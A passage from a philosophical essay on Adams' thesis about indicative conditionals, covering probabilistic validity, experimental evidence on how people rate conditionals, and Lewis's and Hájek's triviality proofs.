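Many philosophers have accepted the thesis mainly because it gives the right answers about particular conditionals, such as those about Sue's job and the snowy road. In 1976 Bas van Fraassen asked what the probability of a six given an even number could be, if not the probability that if the number is even, it's a six. Such examples make the thesis plausible but can't show that it holds without exception. Sikorski quotes Igor Douven as saying that no known argument gives it normative force, although to many it "does ring true". Experimenters have since found conditionals whose probability, as people judge it, is a poor match for the conditional probability, mostly ones whose antecedents have no bearing on their consequents.

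Hájek (2012), in *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, rebuts several arguments for the thesis and complains that nobody has made clear exactly what it says. He takes it as a claim about assertability and argues against it directly. He had earlier proved that when a person's credences take only finitely many values, her conditional credences take more distinct values. If the assertability of a conditional equals a conditional probability, assertability must come in finer grades than probability. Hájek thinks assertability surely comes in coarser grades, and he extends the argument to acceptability and readiness to assent.

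This is convincing as a point about assertion. Speakers sort possible remarks into a few rough grades, and they do not distinguish a remark assertable to degree 0.41 from one assertable to degree 0.42. The belief version has a better answer, because P(B|A) is a ratio of two credences and can easily have a value that neither of them has. A person who can compare P(A and B) with P(A) already has the finer measure and needs no further opinions to supply it.

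We can still ask why this ratio should count as her degree of belief in the conditional. If we answer by defining that degree as the odds at which she would make a conditional bet, the thesis becomes almost true by definition. We would still have to show that English speakers use "if" to express the attitude those odds measure, and Hájek is right that a few well-chosen examples don't settle that.

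### Reasoning from uncertain premises

If conditionals are not true or false, we can't define a valid inference that contains them as one that preserves truth. Adams' alternative starts from the fact that people can be uncertain of the premises of ordinary arguments, which Edgington (1995) illustrates with a story in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. According to a notice, either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student, John, meets Bright hurrying away to an appointment, infers that Dullard will be lecturing, and goes to the pub. A friend there points out that John isn't certain of either premise, and asks what use a valid argument is to him.

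The uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus its probability. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only where at least one premise is false, so its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If John is 99% sure of each of his two premises, he must be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing. With very many premises, the guarantee disappears. A million statements of the form "ticket n won't win" are each almost certain, but their uncertainties add up to 1, and together they imply the falsehood that no ticket will win. Adams and Levine observe that people who reason from two, three or four premises run little risk of accumulating this much uncertainty.

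Adams turned this fact into a definition that also covers simple conditionals. The uncertainty of "if A, B" is 1 − P(B|A), which equals P(not B|A). An inference is valid in Adams' sense if there is no probability function, among those that give every antecedent a positive probability, on which the conclusion's uncertainty exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. (His 1965 article used a different test, that we can make the conclusion as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough. For finitely many premises the two tests agree.)

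Modus ponens, the inference from A and "if A, B" to B, passes. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Ann is out, and 90% sure that Bob is home if Ann is out. The premises' uncertainties add up to 0.2. The probability that Ann is out and Bob is home is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the probability that Bob is home is at least 0.81, and its uncertainty is at most 0.19. The same holds whatever the numbers are. B can fail only if A is false, or if A is true and B is false, so

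P(not B) ≤ P(not A) + P(A)·P(not B|A) ≤ P(not A) + P(not B|A),

and the last expression is the sum of the two uncertainties.

### Three inferences that fail

The best argument for the material conditional depends on the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B". Adams tests this inference with an example in which John sends a telegram saying that he will arrive on the ten o'clock plane, and that if he isn't on it he will be on the two o'clock. Suppose the recipient is then 90% sure that John will be on the ten o'clock plane, and gives the two o'clock a 9% chance and the eleven o'clock 1%. "He will arrive at ten or at eleven" has a probability of 0.91, and so an uncertainty of 0.09. But the probability that he will arrive at eleven if he doesn't arrive at ten is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1, so the conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.9, ten times that of the premise.

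The factor of ten is no accident. By the ratio formula,

uncertainty of "if not A, B" = uncertainty of "A or B" / P(not A).

The conclusion can be much less probable than the premise only when P(not A) is small, that is, when A is already probable. If the recipient is 95% sure that John will come at ten or eleven, but only 50% sure that he will come at ten, then "if he doesn't come at ten, he will come at eleven" has an uncertainty of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and is still 90% probable. Since speakers seldom say "A or B" when they could assert A, Adams can explain, much as Edgington does, why people accept the inference although it is invalid.

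Strengthening the antecedent means inferring "if C and A, B" from "if A, B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which I may be confident that the match will light if you strike it, but think it very unlikely to light if you wet it first. To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 equally likely ways you might strike it. The match lights in 98 of them, fails in one because it is faulty, though dry, and fails in one because it is wet. The premise has an uncertainty of 0.02 and the conclusion an uncertainty of 1.

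Transitivity, the inference from "if A, B" and "if B, C" to "if A, C", fails in a similar way. In Adams' example, the premises are "if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win" and "if Brown wins, Smith will retire to private life", and the conclusion is "if Smith dies before the election, he will retire to private life". Suppose that Brown wins in 50 of 100 equally likely cases. Smith is alive and retires in 49 of these, and he has died before the election in the other. If he dies in no other case, the first premise is certain, the second has an uncertainty of 1/50, and the conclusion has a probability of zero.

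Adams' thesis does support a weaker rule, which lets us infer "if A, C" from "if A, B" and "if A and B, C". In the election case, the second premise would be "if Smith dies and Brown wins, Smith will retire", which nobody believes. Arguments that seem to rely on transitivity are often safe because "if A and B, C" is also true. Adams also proved that his test and the textbook test based on the material conditional always agree when the conclusion contains no conditional.

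The failures are connected. Adams found that if we add any one of several rejected rules to his logic, such as transitivity or the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B", we can derive everything that holds for the material conditional. Adding the method of proof that led to the material conditional earlier, in which we assume A, derive B and conclude "if A, B", has the same result. He thinks this method fails because it assumes that the premises would still be probable if A were true. But the recipient of the telegram, who is confident that John will arrive at ten or at eleven, would give up that belief on learning that John had missed the ten o'clock plane.

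This logic doesn't require conditionals to express propositions, but it allows them to. Stalnaker's semantics, which gives conditionals truth conditions, validates the same inferences among simple conditionals.

### Why certainty survives

The three failing inferences are safe for anyone who is certain of the premises. For "A or B", the formula above divides the premise's uncertainty by P(not A), so if the premise's uncertainty is 0, the conclusion's is too, as long as P(not A) is above 0. In the match example, the premise has exceptions in only 2% of cases, but they include every case in which the match is wet. If it had no exceptions, every wet match you struck would light. Likewise, if Smith retired in every case in which Brown won, and Brown won in every case in which Smith died, Smith would retire in every case in which he died.

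Edgington explains this by the difference between "all" and "almost all". If all kiwis are birds and all birds fly, then all kiwis fly. But although all kiwis are birds and almost all birds fly, no kiwi flies. If a premise is even slightly uncertain, the probability of the conclusion can drop to zero. This helps to explain why the material conditional works so well in mathematics, where people reason from what they have proved, but misleads them about uncertain matters such as planes and elections.

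Some philosophers think an inference only needs to preserve certainty. Liu (2021), in *Two Criteria of Reasonable Inferences*, argues that Adams' test is too strict, and applies both standards to Vann McGee's counterexample to modus ponens. Before the American election of 1980, Ronald Reagan was far ahead of the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. A Republican would very probably win, and if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. But it was not probable that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, since Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. If we give Reagan 90%, Carter 9% and Anderson 1%, the probabilities are the same as for John's three planes. Someone certain that a Republican would win could safely draw the conclusion, so the case is a counterexample only if inferences must preserve high probability.

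By the weaker standard, modus ponens is valid here, but so is the inference from "A or B" to "if not A, B". That standard also gives no guidance to the recipient of the telegram, who is certain of nothing. People are seldom certain of a conditional about planes or elections, and as Edgington notes, they would find it hard to tell certainty from near-certainty. Adams' standard is therefore more useful for most everyday reasoning.

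McGee's first premise has a conditional as its consequent, so it lies outside Adams' logic, which has no general way to assign probabilities to compounds of conditionals. Adams could treat the denial of "if A, B" as "if A, not B", but he did not know how to analyze "Either if John passes history he will graduate, or if he doesn't pass history he won't graduate". He thought people would probably take it to mean that one of the two conditionals is assertable, though the speaker doesn't know which. Adams later called the lack of a uniform account of compounds probably the most radical implication of his approach, and reported that David Lewis took it to show that the approach departs too far from orthodox theory.

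## Do people judge conditionals by conditional probability?

Adams' thesis is partly a claim about how people judge simple conditionals, and psychologists have been testing different versions of it since the early 2000s. In most experiments, participants say how probable a conditional is. This tests what psychologists call the Equation, the claim that people give "if A, B" the probability P(B|A). Other experiments test whether P(B|A) measures how acceptable people find a conditional, or whether people accept a conditional just when P(B|A) is high. The Equation fits people's judgments well for most everyday conditionals, but much less well when A has no bearing on B.

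### Packs of cards

Experimenters can avoid guessing at people's credences by telling them all the frequencies. Evans, Handley and Over (2003) did this in three experiments in *Conditionals and conditional probability*. Participants learned how often both p and q, only p, only q, and neither occurred, and then judged the probability of "if p then q". Their answers could match the probability of the material conditional, the conditional probability or the probability of the conjunction "p and q" (2/3, 1/3 and 1/6 for the covered die). The results ruled out the material conditional. Half the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the conjunction.

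Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm ran a similar experiment in the same year, which Niels Skovgaard-Olsen describes in his dissertation, *Putting Inferentialism and the Suppositional Theory of Conditionals to the Test*. Their participants considered packs of 2,000 cards with coloured letters on them, and judged sentences such as "if there is an A on the card, it is red". Each pack gives the three candidate answers different values:

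| | Pack 1 | Pack 2 | Pack 3 | Pack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, red | 900 | 900 | 90 | 100 |
| A, not red | 100 | 900 | 10 | 100 |
| not A, red | 500 | 100 | 950 | 900 |
| not A, not red | 500 | 100 | 950 | 900 |
| Conditional probability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Conjunction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Material conditional | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

Someone who follows the Equation will give the same answer for packs 1 and 3, although red As are ten times as common in pack 1. Someone who judges by the material conditional will find the sentence far more probable in pack 4 than in pack 2, only because pack 4 has fewer As. Most participants followed the Equation, and a minority judged by the conjunction.

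The size of this minority varies. *Thinking about conditionals* (Evans, Handley and colleagues, 2007) gave 120 people three tasks with abstract conditionals. Skovgaard-Olsen reports that 58% of them answered with the conditional probability and 38% with the probability of the conjunction. In a 2007 experiment by Oberauer and colleagues, the shares were 70% and 18%. Answers that match the material conditional are rare in such experiments.

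The conjunction is an odd answer, since it makes the sentence improbable for pack 3 just because As are rare there, even though nine in ten of them are red. Evans and his colleagues found that people who gave the conditional probability generally had higher cognitive ability, and suspected that the conjunction answer came from a combination of abstract material and lower ability. Perhaps these participants begin the Ramsey test by picturing a card with a red A, but don't go on to compare the red As with the other As. I find this more plausible than the idea that they use "if" to mean "and", although the link with ability doesn't prove it.

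People's answers are more divided when the question is about truth. In 2013 Baratgin, Over and Politzer showed participants photographs of a chip falling from one box into another. A child had either said "If the chip is round, then it is white" or made a bet in the same words. Participants judged whether the statement was true, false or neither, or whether the child had won the bet, lost it or neither. Their answers for statements and bets did not differ significantly, which supports Adams' assumption that people judge the two alike. But when participants could see both the chip's shape and its colour, only 38.6% consistently answered "neither" for statements about a chip that wasn't round. Another 35.6% treated the statement as a conjunction, and 13.9% as a material conditional.

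### Everyday conditionals

Card experiments test the Equation most directly, but people rarely learn frequencies before they judge a conditional. *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) instead used everyday causal claims, such as "If the cost of petrol increases then traffic congestion will improve". Participants rated the probability of each true-false combination of A and B. From these ratings the researchers calculated P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not A), and measured how well each predicted the participants' ratings of the conditional. A higher P(A) would have raised those ratings if people had judged by the conjunction, and lowered them if they had judged by the material conditional. P(B|A) was by far the strongest predictor, and no pattern of conjunction answers appeared with these realistic sentences.

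This is good evidence for the Equation, but the sentences had something in common. The usual measure of how much A matters to B is the difference

ΔP = P(B|A) − P(B|not A).

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out that ΔP ranged only from 0.23 to 0.32 in this material, so every antecedent raised the probability of its consequent by about the same amount. With so little variation, the experiment could hardly have shown whether people also care about relevance.

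### How acceptable is a conditional?

Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge tested the acceptability version of Adams' thesis in 2010. They wrote 30 short contexts, each followed by a conditional. Ten conditionals expressed deductive inferences, ten expressed inductive inferences, which rely on frequencies, and ten expressed abductive inferences, which rely on what would best explain the facts. In one deductive example, the context is that everyone in class 6C got at least a B for a maths test, and the conditional is that if Ben is in class 6C, he got at least a B. One group of participants rated how acceptable each conditional was. Another group supposed that the antecedent was true and rated the consequent.

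The two sets of ratings differed, and the size of the difference depended on the type of inference. The correlation between them was 0.88 for deductive conditionals, 0.81 for abductive ones and 0.65 for inductive ones. Sikorski notes that the study considered five versions of the thesis, the strongest of which requires strict equality, and that only the weakest, which requires only a moderate correlation, held for all three types.

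The online *Case study on acceptability of indicative conditionals* describes a later replication with 160 people, which confirmed part of this. Acceptability was again lower than conditional probability, by an average of 0.44 points on the rating scale. The gap was 0.24 points for deductive conditionals, 0.46 for abductive ones and 0.62 for inductive ones, but the replicators did not think these differences were enough to conclude that the types differ. Ratings of the deductive conditionals were generally high, which left less room for a gap. So the evidence that acceptability is lower than conditional probability is stronger than the evidence that the size of the gap depends on the type of inference.

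In 2012 Douven and Verbrugge compared the threshold version, on which people accept a conditional exactly when P(B|A) is high, with a rival that also requires P(B|A) to be higher than P(B). Sikorski's example "If I eat an apple today, I will not inherit 1000000$ today" meets the first condition but not the second, because its conditional probability is nearly 1 but eating an apple doesn't change the chance of inheriting. The rival predicted people's judgements better. The threshold version did especially badly when the antecedent was irrelevant to the consequent or lowered its probability.

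### When the antecedent makes no difference

Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer (2016), in *The Relevance Effect and Conditionals*, tested both the Equation and the acceptability version with conditionals of this kind. In one of the twelve scenarios, Sophia is looking for a Christmas present for her son Tim, who loves live role-playing. Getting parts of an orc costume would make it more probable that Tim will be excited about his present, getting a Barbie doll would make it less probable, and whether Sophia regularly wears shoes makes no difference. The researchers recruited 577 people online and analysed the answers of 348, who rated the probability of various consequents on the supposition of their antecedents and then rated the corresponding conditionals. Ordinary conditionals were rated by 183 people, about half of whom judged probability and half acceptability. The others rated sentences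 with "even if".

The Equation did well when the antecedent supported the consequent. An increase of one percentage point in the conditional probability went with an increase of 0.78 points in the rating of the conditional. The increase was 0.60 points when the antecedent counted against the consequent and 0.42 when it was irrelevant. When participants put the conditional probability at 100%, the estimated rating of the conditional was 97% with a supporting antecedent, 63% with one that counted against the consequent and 46% with an irrelevant one. The results for probability and acceptability were the same. The Equation fits "even if" sentences better than the conditionals it was proposed for, because their ratings followed conditional probability closely in all three cases, with an increase of 0.78 points throughout.

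When the antecedent was irrelevant to the consequent, some people still followed the conditional probability, while others almost ignored it. Skovgaard-Olsen and his colleagues suggest that people normally assume the antecedent supports the consequent and judge the conditional directly by P(B|A). When they notice that the antecedent doesn't support the consequent, they rate the conditional lower. This would explain why earlier experiments with everyday sentences supported the Equation so strongly.

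I think the effect of relevance is real. In 2025 Zhan and Wang argued that it might come from ratings at the ends of the scale, 0% and 100%. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) replied that Zhan and Wang's statistical model was meant for counts of yes-or-no outcomes and gives meaningless results for ratings on a continuous scale. Zhan and Wang's main comparison also kept only about 31% of their data. When Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer analysed both sets of data with suitable models, relevance still made a difference, even after they removed the extreme ratings from the 2016 data. They also cite a 2021 experiment that found the effect when participants watched the events in animations and did not have to rely on background knowledge.

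It is less clear whether relevance is part of what "if" means. *Relevance differently affects the truth, acceptability, and probability evaluations* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues, 2017) compared "if" sentences with sentences that used "and", "but" and "therefore". Relevance strongly affected how probable and acceptable people found all four kinds of sentence, but hardly affected whether they judged them true. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* (2025) found something similar when participants classified sentences such as "if somebody smokes weed, she will feel dizzy" as true or false. Statistical relevance predicted their answers poorly, and the results supported a weak version of Adams' thesis.

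Bourlier, Jacquet and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect*, argue that people look for a connection between any two clauses they hear together. If someone says that John took the train to Istanbul and that he has family there, we assume he went to see them. The researchers gave 50 French speakers eight pairs of clauses, each joined by "if", joined by "and", or set side by side as separate sentences. Participants chose "as a result" or "despite this" as the link between the clauses, or rejected both. For pairs in which the first event would naturally lead to the second, they chose "as a result" about equally often for all three forms. For the other pairs, they chose "despite this" in 126 of 200 cases with "if", but in 149 with "and" and 153 with separate sentences. By the researchers' own criterion, the lower figure for "if" favours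 the opposing view, that "if" itself calls for a connection. Participants did not rate probabilities, so the experiment bears only indirectly on the Equation.

Another possibility is that "if" signals relevance, much as Jackson thought it signals robustness. Sikorski reports experiments from 2019 in which the suggestion of relevance did not behave like something hearers merely infer from the conversation, so the researchers thought this explanation the most likely. Sikorski would restrict the Equation to conditionals with ΔP above 0, which fits the results so far.

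These results don't support the material conditional. Its probability is never lower than P(B|A), so when people rate a conditional below P(B|A), their ratings are further from the material conditional's probability than P(B|A) is. The results also don't show that people lack the conditional belief. The participants who gave a low rating to the conditional about Sophia's shoes had already said how probable Tim's excitement was on the supposition that she wears them. They could consider it very probable and still rate the conditional low. The experiments therefore count against using ratings of the sentence as an exact measure of the conditional belief.

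### Two boxes of tickets

Some philosophers think the Equation also fails for conditionals whose antecedents are plainly relevant. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, discuss a case that Justin Khoo and Paolo Santorio adapted from Stefan Kaufmann. You drew a ticket from one of two boxes, chosen at random, and don't know which. Each box held 100 tickets. In Box 1, 90 tickets were red, and 81 of those had a dot. In Box 2, 10 tickets were red, and one of those had a dot. How likely is it that if you drew a red ticket, it had a dot?

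It is tempting to take the boxes one at a time. If you drew from box 1, the answer is 0.9, and if you drew from box 2, it is 0.1. The boxes were equally likely, so we take the average:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

But there were 200 tickets, each equally likely to be the one you drew. Of the 100 red ones, 82 had a dot, so the conditional probability is 0.82. We can also reach this figure by averaging over the boxes, as long as we use their probabilities given a red ticket. Since 90 of the 100 red tickets were in box 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1:

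0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Kaufmann calls the first method the local interpretation of the conditional, and thinks people often use it. In his original 2004 example, someone is about to draw a ball from one of two bags, and the conditional is "If I pick a red ball, it will have a black spot". The local interpretation gives a probability of 0.3, while the conditional probability is 0.6. Kaufmann informally asked ten people, and nine said the probability was low. He concluded that conditionals have a local interpretation as well as the usual one. Khoo likewise holds that the ticket sentence has two readings.

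*Adams Thesis and the Local Interpretation of Conditionals* reports a more even split on the bags in another informal survey, and gives several reasons to doubt that people use the local method systematically. Suppose that bag Y is in play with probability 3/4 and bag X with probability 1/4. Rose knows which it is and reports correctly 99.9% of the time. Consider "If Rose says that bag X is in play, then bag Y is in play". The consequent is certainly false if the bag is X and certainly true if it is Y, so the local method gives the sentence a probability of 3/4. Hardly anyone would agree with that figure, and the conditional probability is about 0.003.

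The local method can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose there are two equally likely bags of 30 balls. In one bag, 9 of the 10 red balls and 2 of the 20 white balls have a spot. In the other, 2 of the 20 red balls and 9 of the 10 white balls have a spot. The local method gives a probability of 1/2 to both "if I pick a red ball first, it will have a spot" and "if I pick a white ball first, it will have a spot". The first ball must be red or white, but the probability that it will have a spot is only 11/30.

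Michael Zhao has suggested that the local reading is about making the antecedent true, not observing that it is true. This could explain some of the low answers to Kaufmann's question. Drawing a red ball at random is evidence about which bag it came from. But if I look into the bag and deliberately pick out a red ball, its colour is no evidence about which bag it is, and the probability of a spot is 0.3. In that case 0.3 is also the conditional probability, so people who imagine this case are applying Adams' thesis to a different story.

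Ciardelli and Ommundsen accept that conditionals with "will" have a second reading, but they think the ticket sentence, which is about the past, has only one. They consider the answer of 1/2 a fallacy. We can calculate the probability of an ordinary proposition by averaging its probabilities given each box, weighted by the boxes' present probabilities. Ciardelli and Ommundsen argue that this rule, the law of total probability, does not hold for conditionals, and that people apply it to them because it is usually reliable. We can see the mistake without settling whether the law fails. Anyone who supposes that the ticket was red should also suppose that it probably came from box 1, and a person who answers 1/2 has not taken this into account.

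Someone who made this mistake in setting betting prices would lose money. Suppose she sells bets that return the price if the ticket wasn't red, and otherwise pay a dollar if it had a dot. If she charges 50 cents because that is the local answer, then for every 100 red tickets she will take in $50 and pay out $82. Kaufmann offered a betting argument for the local answer, in which the bookmaker will learn which bag is in play. But he weighted her possible gains by the probability of each bag, when he should have used the probability of that bag together with the antecedent. *Adams Thesis and the Local Interpretation of Conditionals* shows that with the correct weights, the fair price is the conditional probability.

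### The word of Sherlock Holmes

Vann McGee's counterexample of 2000 relies on trust in an expert. Murdoch has drowned in his garden lake, with no sign of foul play. A man who is probably Sherlock Holmes, but could be a fraud, says that it was murder, that Brown almost certainly did it, and that if Brown didn't kill Murdoch, someone else did. McGee reasons that this last conditional is certainly right if the man is Holmes, and that since he very probably is Holmes, the conditional is very probable.

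Suppose you are 95% confident that the man is Holmes, and you assign the other 5% to his being a fraud and Murdoch's death being an accident. You divide the 95% into 94% for Brown as the murderer and 1% for someone else. The probability that Brown didn't do it is then 5% + 1% = 6%, so the conditional probability that someone else did it, given that Brown didn't, is only 1/6.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen again diagnose a fallacy. McGee's reasoning has the form "A is likely, and B is certain given A, so B is likely", which is sound when B is an ordinary proposition but can fail when B is a conditional, as the covered die shows. The probability that the roll wasn't a one is 5/6. Given that it wasn't a one, it is certain that if it was a one or a three, it was a three. But before we learn anything about the roll, the probability of "if it was a one or a three, it was a three" is only 1/2.

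A similar error arises in the Holmes case and the ticket case because in both the antecedent is evidence about the background. Holmes was almost certain that Brown did it. If Brown didn't, the man is much more likely to be a fraud, and you have less reason to trust what he said about other murderers. If you suppose Brown is innocent, your confidence that the man is Holmes should fall from 95% to 1/6.

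McGee's high figure fits the material conditional, which is true if Brown or someone else killed Murdoch and has a probability of 95%. Williamson could therefore count the case in his favour, especially as he stresses that people accept conditionals on trust. But the 95% is little help to a detective deciding where to look next if Brown turns out to have an alibi, because in five out of six such cases there would be no murderer.

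## Can one proposition match the conditional probability in every state of belief?

Most experiments on everyday conditionals support Adams' thesis. The simplest explanation would be that "if A, B" expresses a proposition whose probability is P(B|A) in every state of belief, as Stalnaker's thesis claims. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, called this "the nicest explanation" and argued that it cannot be right. The proposition would have to be a single set of worlds, and several proofs show that no set has the required probability in every state of belief. The proofs rely on different premises, so anyone who still wants such a proposition has to decide which premises to reject.

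### Edgington's two questions

Edgington's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy needs almost no mathematics. It starts from two questions:

- Someone is certain that "A and not B" is false, but not certain that A is false. Should she be certain that if A, B?
- Someone thinks A unlikely. Could she reasonably think it unlikely that if A, B?

It seems that someone who knows only that at least one of two balls, x and y, is red should be certain that if x isn't red, y is. It also seems that someone who doubts that Sue will get a job offer can doubt that she will decline if she gets one. Both judgments fit the conditional probabilities. Now suppose that some proposition X has the probability P(B|A) in every state of belief. Either X is true at every world where A ⊃ B is true, or X is false at some world where A ⊃ B is true.

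If X is true wherever A is false, P(X) can't be lower than P(not A). In Sue's case, P(not A) is 0.9, so P(X) is at least 0.9. The probability that she will decline given an offer is 0.1, so P(X) does not match the conditional probability.

If X is false at one of them, Williamson's argument for the material conditional has already shown that a person can be certain of B given A and still give X a credence of at most 1/2, so X again does not match the conditional probability.

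The argument assumes that X is true or false at each world and is the same proposition for all the people compared. It assumes nothing about how people should change their minds.

Edgington had given a longer version in 1986 that does not depend on exact numbers. For each combination of truth values for A and B, she asked whether "if A, B" could be true in some cases and false in others. Suppose it could vary when A is false and B is true. John says that he posted a reply to a friend's letter, and the friend knows that no reply reached her. She is certain that if he posted it, she didn't receive it. But if he didn't post it, the truth of the conditional would depend on something further, perhaps on whether a posted letter would have got lost, and she would have to be unsure of the conditional, which she isn't. The一same argument applies when A and B are both false, because someone who knows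 that John and Mary spent the evening together, but not whether they went to the party, is certain that if John went, Mary did. When A is true, the conditional has the same truth value as B. Only the material conditional is left, and it is probably true whenever A is probably false, yet people who think A is unlikely can still doubt "if A, B".

### Lewis's proof

Lewis's proof of 1976 is about what happens when a person learns whether B is true. It has four premises:

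- The equation: P(A → B) = P(B|A) in every state of belief in which P(A) is positive.
- Fixed content: A → B is the same proposition in every state of belief.
- Closure: if P is a possible state of belief, so is the state that results from conditionalizing P on any proposition with positive probability.
- Ordinary probability: A → B obeys the same laws of probability as other propositions.

Take any state in which "A and B" and "A and not B" both have positive probability.

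1. P(A → B) = P(A → B|B)·P(B) + P(A → B|not B)·P(not B). This is the law of total probability, which applies to A → B by the premise of ordinary probability.
2. P(A → B|B) = P(B|A and B) = 1. By closure, the state of someone who has just learned B is a possible state of belief, so the equation applies to it. By fixed content, A → B is still the proposition it was in line 1.
3. P(A → B|not B) = P(B|A and not B) = 0, by the same three premises.
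4. Therefore P(A → B) = 1·P(B) + 0·P(not B) = P(B).
5. By the equation, P(A → B) is also P(B|A). Therefore P(B|A) = P(B).

So no antecedent compatible with both B and its negation could ever make B more or less probable. For the covered die, let A be "it was low" and B "it was a two". If the friend reports a two, the listener's credence in a two given a low roll rises to 1. If he reports that it wasn't a two, it falls to 0. He will report a two with probability 1/6, so line 4 gives

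P(low → two) = 1 × 1/6 + 0 × 5/6 = 1/6,

although the conditional probability is 1/3.

A listener who hears only that the roll was not a two gives positive credence to worlds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Her conditional credence is 0, so the proposition must be false at all five. Another listener, who hears only that the roll was neither a one nor a three, gives positive credence to worlds 2, 4, 5 and 6. His conditional credence is 1, so the proposition must be true at all four. No proposition can match both credences, because it would have to be both true and false at world 4.

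The arithmetic also shows that a person's conditional probability can't be her credence in any one proposition, whatever "if" means. If she plans to conditionalize, she expects her credence in an ordinary proposition to stay the same on average, because possible rises and falls balance out. But her credence in a two given a low roll is 1/3 now, while the average of its possible values after she learns whether the roll was a two, weighted by their probability, is 1/6.

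Lewis called his theorems triviality results because they show that the equation can hold only in very simple states of belief. Suppose a person gives positive credence to three incompatible propositions E, F and G. Let A be "E or F", and let B be E. Then P(B|A) is P(E)/(P(E) + P(F)). This is more than P(E), because G has some of her credence, so line 5 is false. The equation can hold only for people who never give positive credence to more than two incompatible propositions.

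### What can a person learn?

A critic might object that closure allows too many propositions to be someone's total evidence. A person's total evidence is usually specific, but the negation of a specific proposition usually isn't. A listener might see that the roll was a two, but perhaps nobody's total evidence is ever just that it wasn't a two. Lewis accepted this objection and repaired the proof by assuming only that people conditionalize on the members of some finite partition, a list of possible pieces of evidence exactly one of which is true.

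Suppose the friend has a poor view and can tell only whether the roll was a one or a two, a three or a four, or a five or a six. Consider "if it wasn't a six, it was a one or a two". Ruling out a six leaves five worlds, so the conditional probability is 2/5. It rises to 1 if the friend reports a one or a two, and falls to 0 if he makes either of the other reports. Each report has a probability of 1/3, so the average is 1/3, and the law of total probability again conflicts with the equation.

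Another objection, which Lewis credits to Anthony Appiah, is that reasonable people never conditionalize in the strict sense, because they would then be certain of the evidence and willing to bet at any odds that they hadn't misread it. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would still conditionalize. She never misreads her evidence, so insurance against such mistakes would be a waste of money for her. But he granted that ordinary people do better to be cautious, and turned to a rule of Richard Jeffrey's that allows for this. Under Jeffrey's rule, the evidence raises the probability of some proposition E to a value below 1 and leaves credences given E and given not E unchanged.

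The equation also fails under Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a dim glimpse of the die raises the probability of a two from 1/6 to 1/3, and a better one raises it to 1/2, with the remaining probability always split equally among the other five numbers. The probability of a low roll then goes from 1/2 to 3/5 to 7/10, so the probability of a two given a low roll goes from 1/3 to 5/9 to 5/7, rising by about 0.22 and then by about 0.16. But under Jeffrey's rule, equal steps in the probability of a two must change the probability of any fixed proposition by equal amounts, so no proposition can match the conditional probability in all three states. Lewis's general proof also relies on the fact that the conditional probability is a ratio and does not change linearly, as the probability of a fixed proposition must.

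In 2011 Hájek gave a broader reply to critics of conditionalization. He assumed only that the rule for revising beliefs is what he calls bold and moderate. A rule is bold if it makes a person certain of what she learns, and moderate if it never lowers a proposition's probability from positive to zero when that proposition implies what she learned. Conditionalization has both properties, and according to Hájek so do several of its rivals. His proof requires the person to learn only one thing, here that the roll was not a two.

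1. By the equation, P(low → two) = 1/3, which is more than P(two) = 1/6. So "low → two, and it wasn't a two" has positive probability.
2. The listener learns that it wasn't a two. By moderation, "low → two, and it wasn't a two" still has positive probability, and therefore so does "low → two".
3. By moderation, "it was low, and it wasn't a two" also keeps a positive probability, so P(low) is still positive.
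4. By boldness, P(two) is now 0, so P(two|low) = 0.
5. P(low → two) is positive and P(two|low) is 0, so the equation has failed.

Van Fraassen (2024), in *Probabilities of Conditionals: Three Easy Pieces*, thinks this proof is less general than it looks. He argues that, by symmetry, a bold rule that depends only on the person's old credences and what she learns must be conditionalization. Hájek's proof is then more general only because it covers rules that use further information, such as how similar different worlds are.

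*A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals* (Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz 2024) makes a stronger criticism. It compares two people, Bob and Alice, who update in different ways. Bob treats the conditional as another proposition in his probability space and updates all his credences together by conditionalizing. On the covered die, he starts with a credence of 1/3 in "if it was low, it was a two", and half of that credence falls on the possibility that the roll was a two. When he learns that it wasn't, he loses that half and divides the remaining 1/6 by 5/6. He ends up with a credence of 1/5 that if the roll was low it was a two, though he is certain that it wasn't a two.

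A bookmaker can exploit this. Bob will pay 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the roll was low. He will also pay 20 cents each for five bets that each pay a dollar if the conditional holds and return his money if the roll was high. If the roll was high, he loses 40 cents. If it was a one or a three, he gains 60 cents on the first bet and loses a dollar on the other five, so he again loses 40 cents.

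Alice updates her beliefs about the number first, and then works out a new probability for the conditional from those beliefs. She arrives at 0. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz conclude that Bob's method is at fault and the equation is not. Bob has broken a rule much weaker than the equation, that if A is possible and B is not, "if A, B" has no probability. (Bradley's preservation result depends on a very similar rule.)

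They are right that nobody should end up like Bob, but Hájek can agree. Bob is unusual only in applying ordinary learning to the conditional, as one would expect if it were a proposition. Alice gets a sensible answer because she does not carry her old credence in the conditional through the update. Her method suits someone who thinks conditional beliefs are derived from other beliefs. If the conditional is a proposition in its own right, we need to know why it is exempt from the rule she applies to other propositions.

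### Counting the tickets

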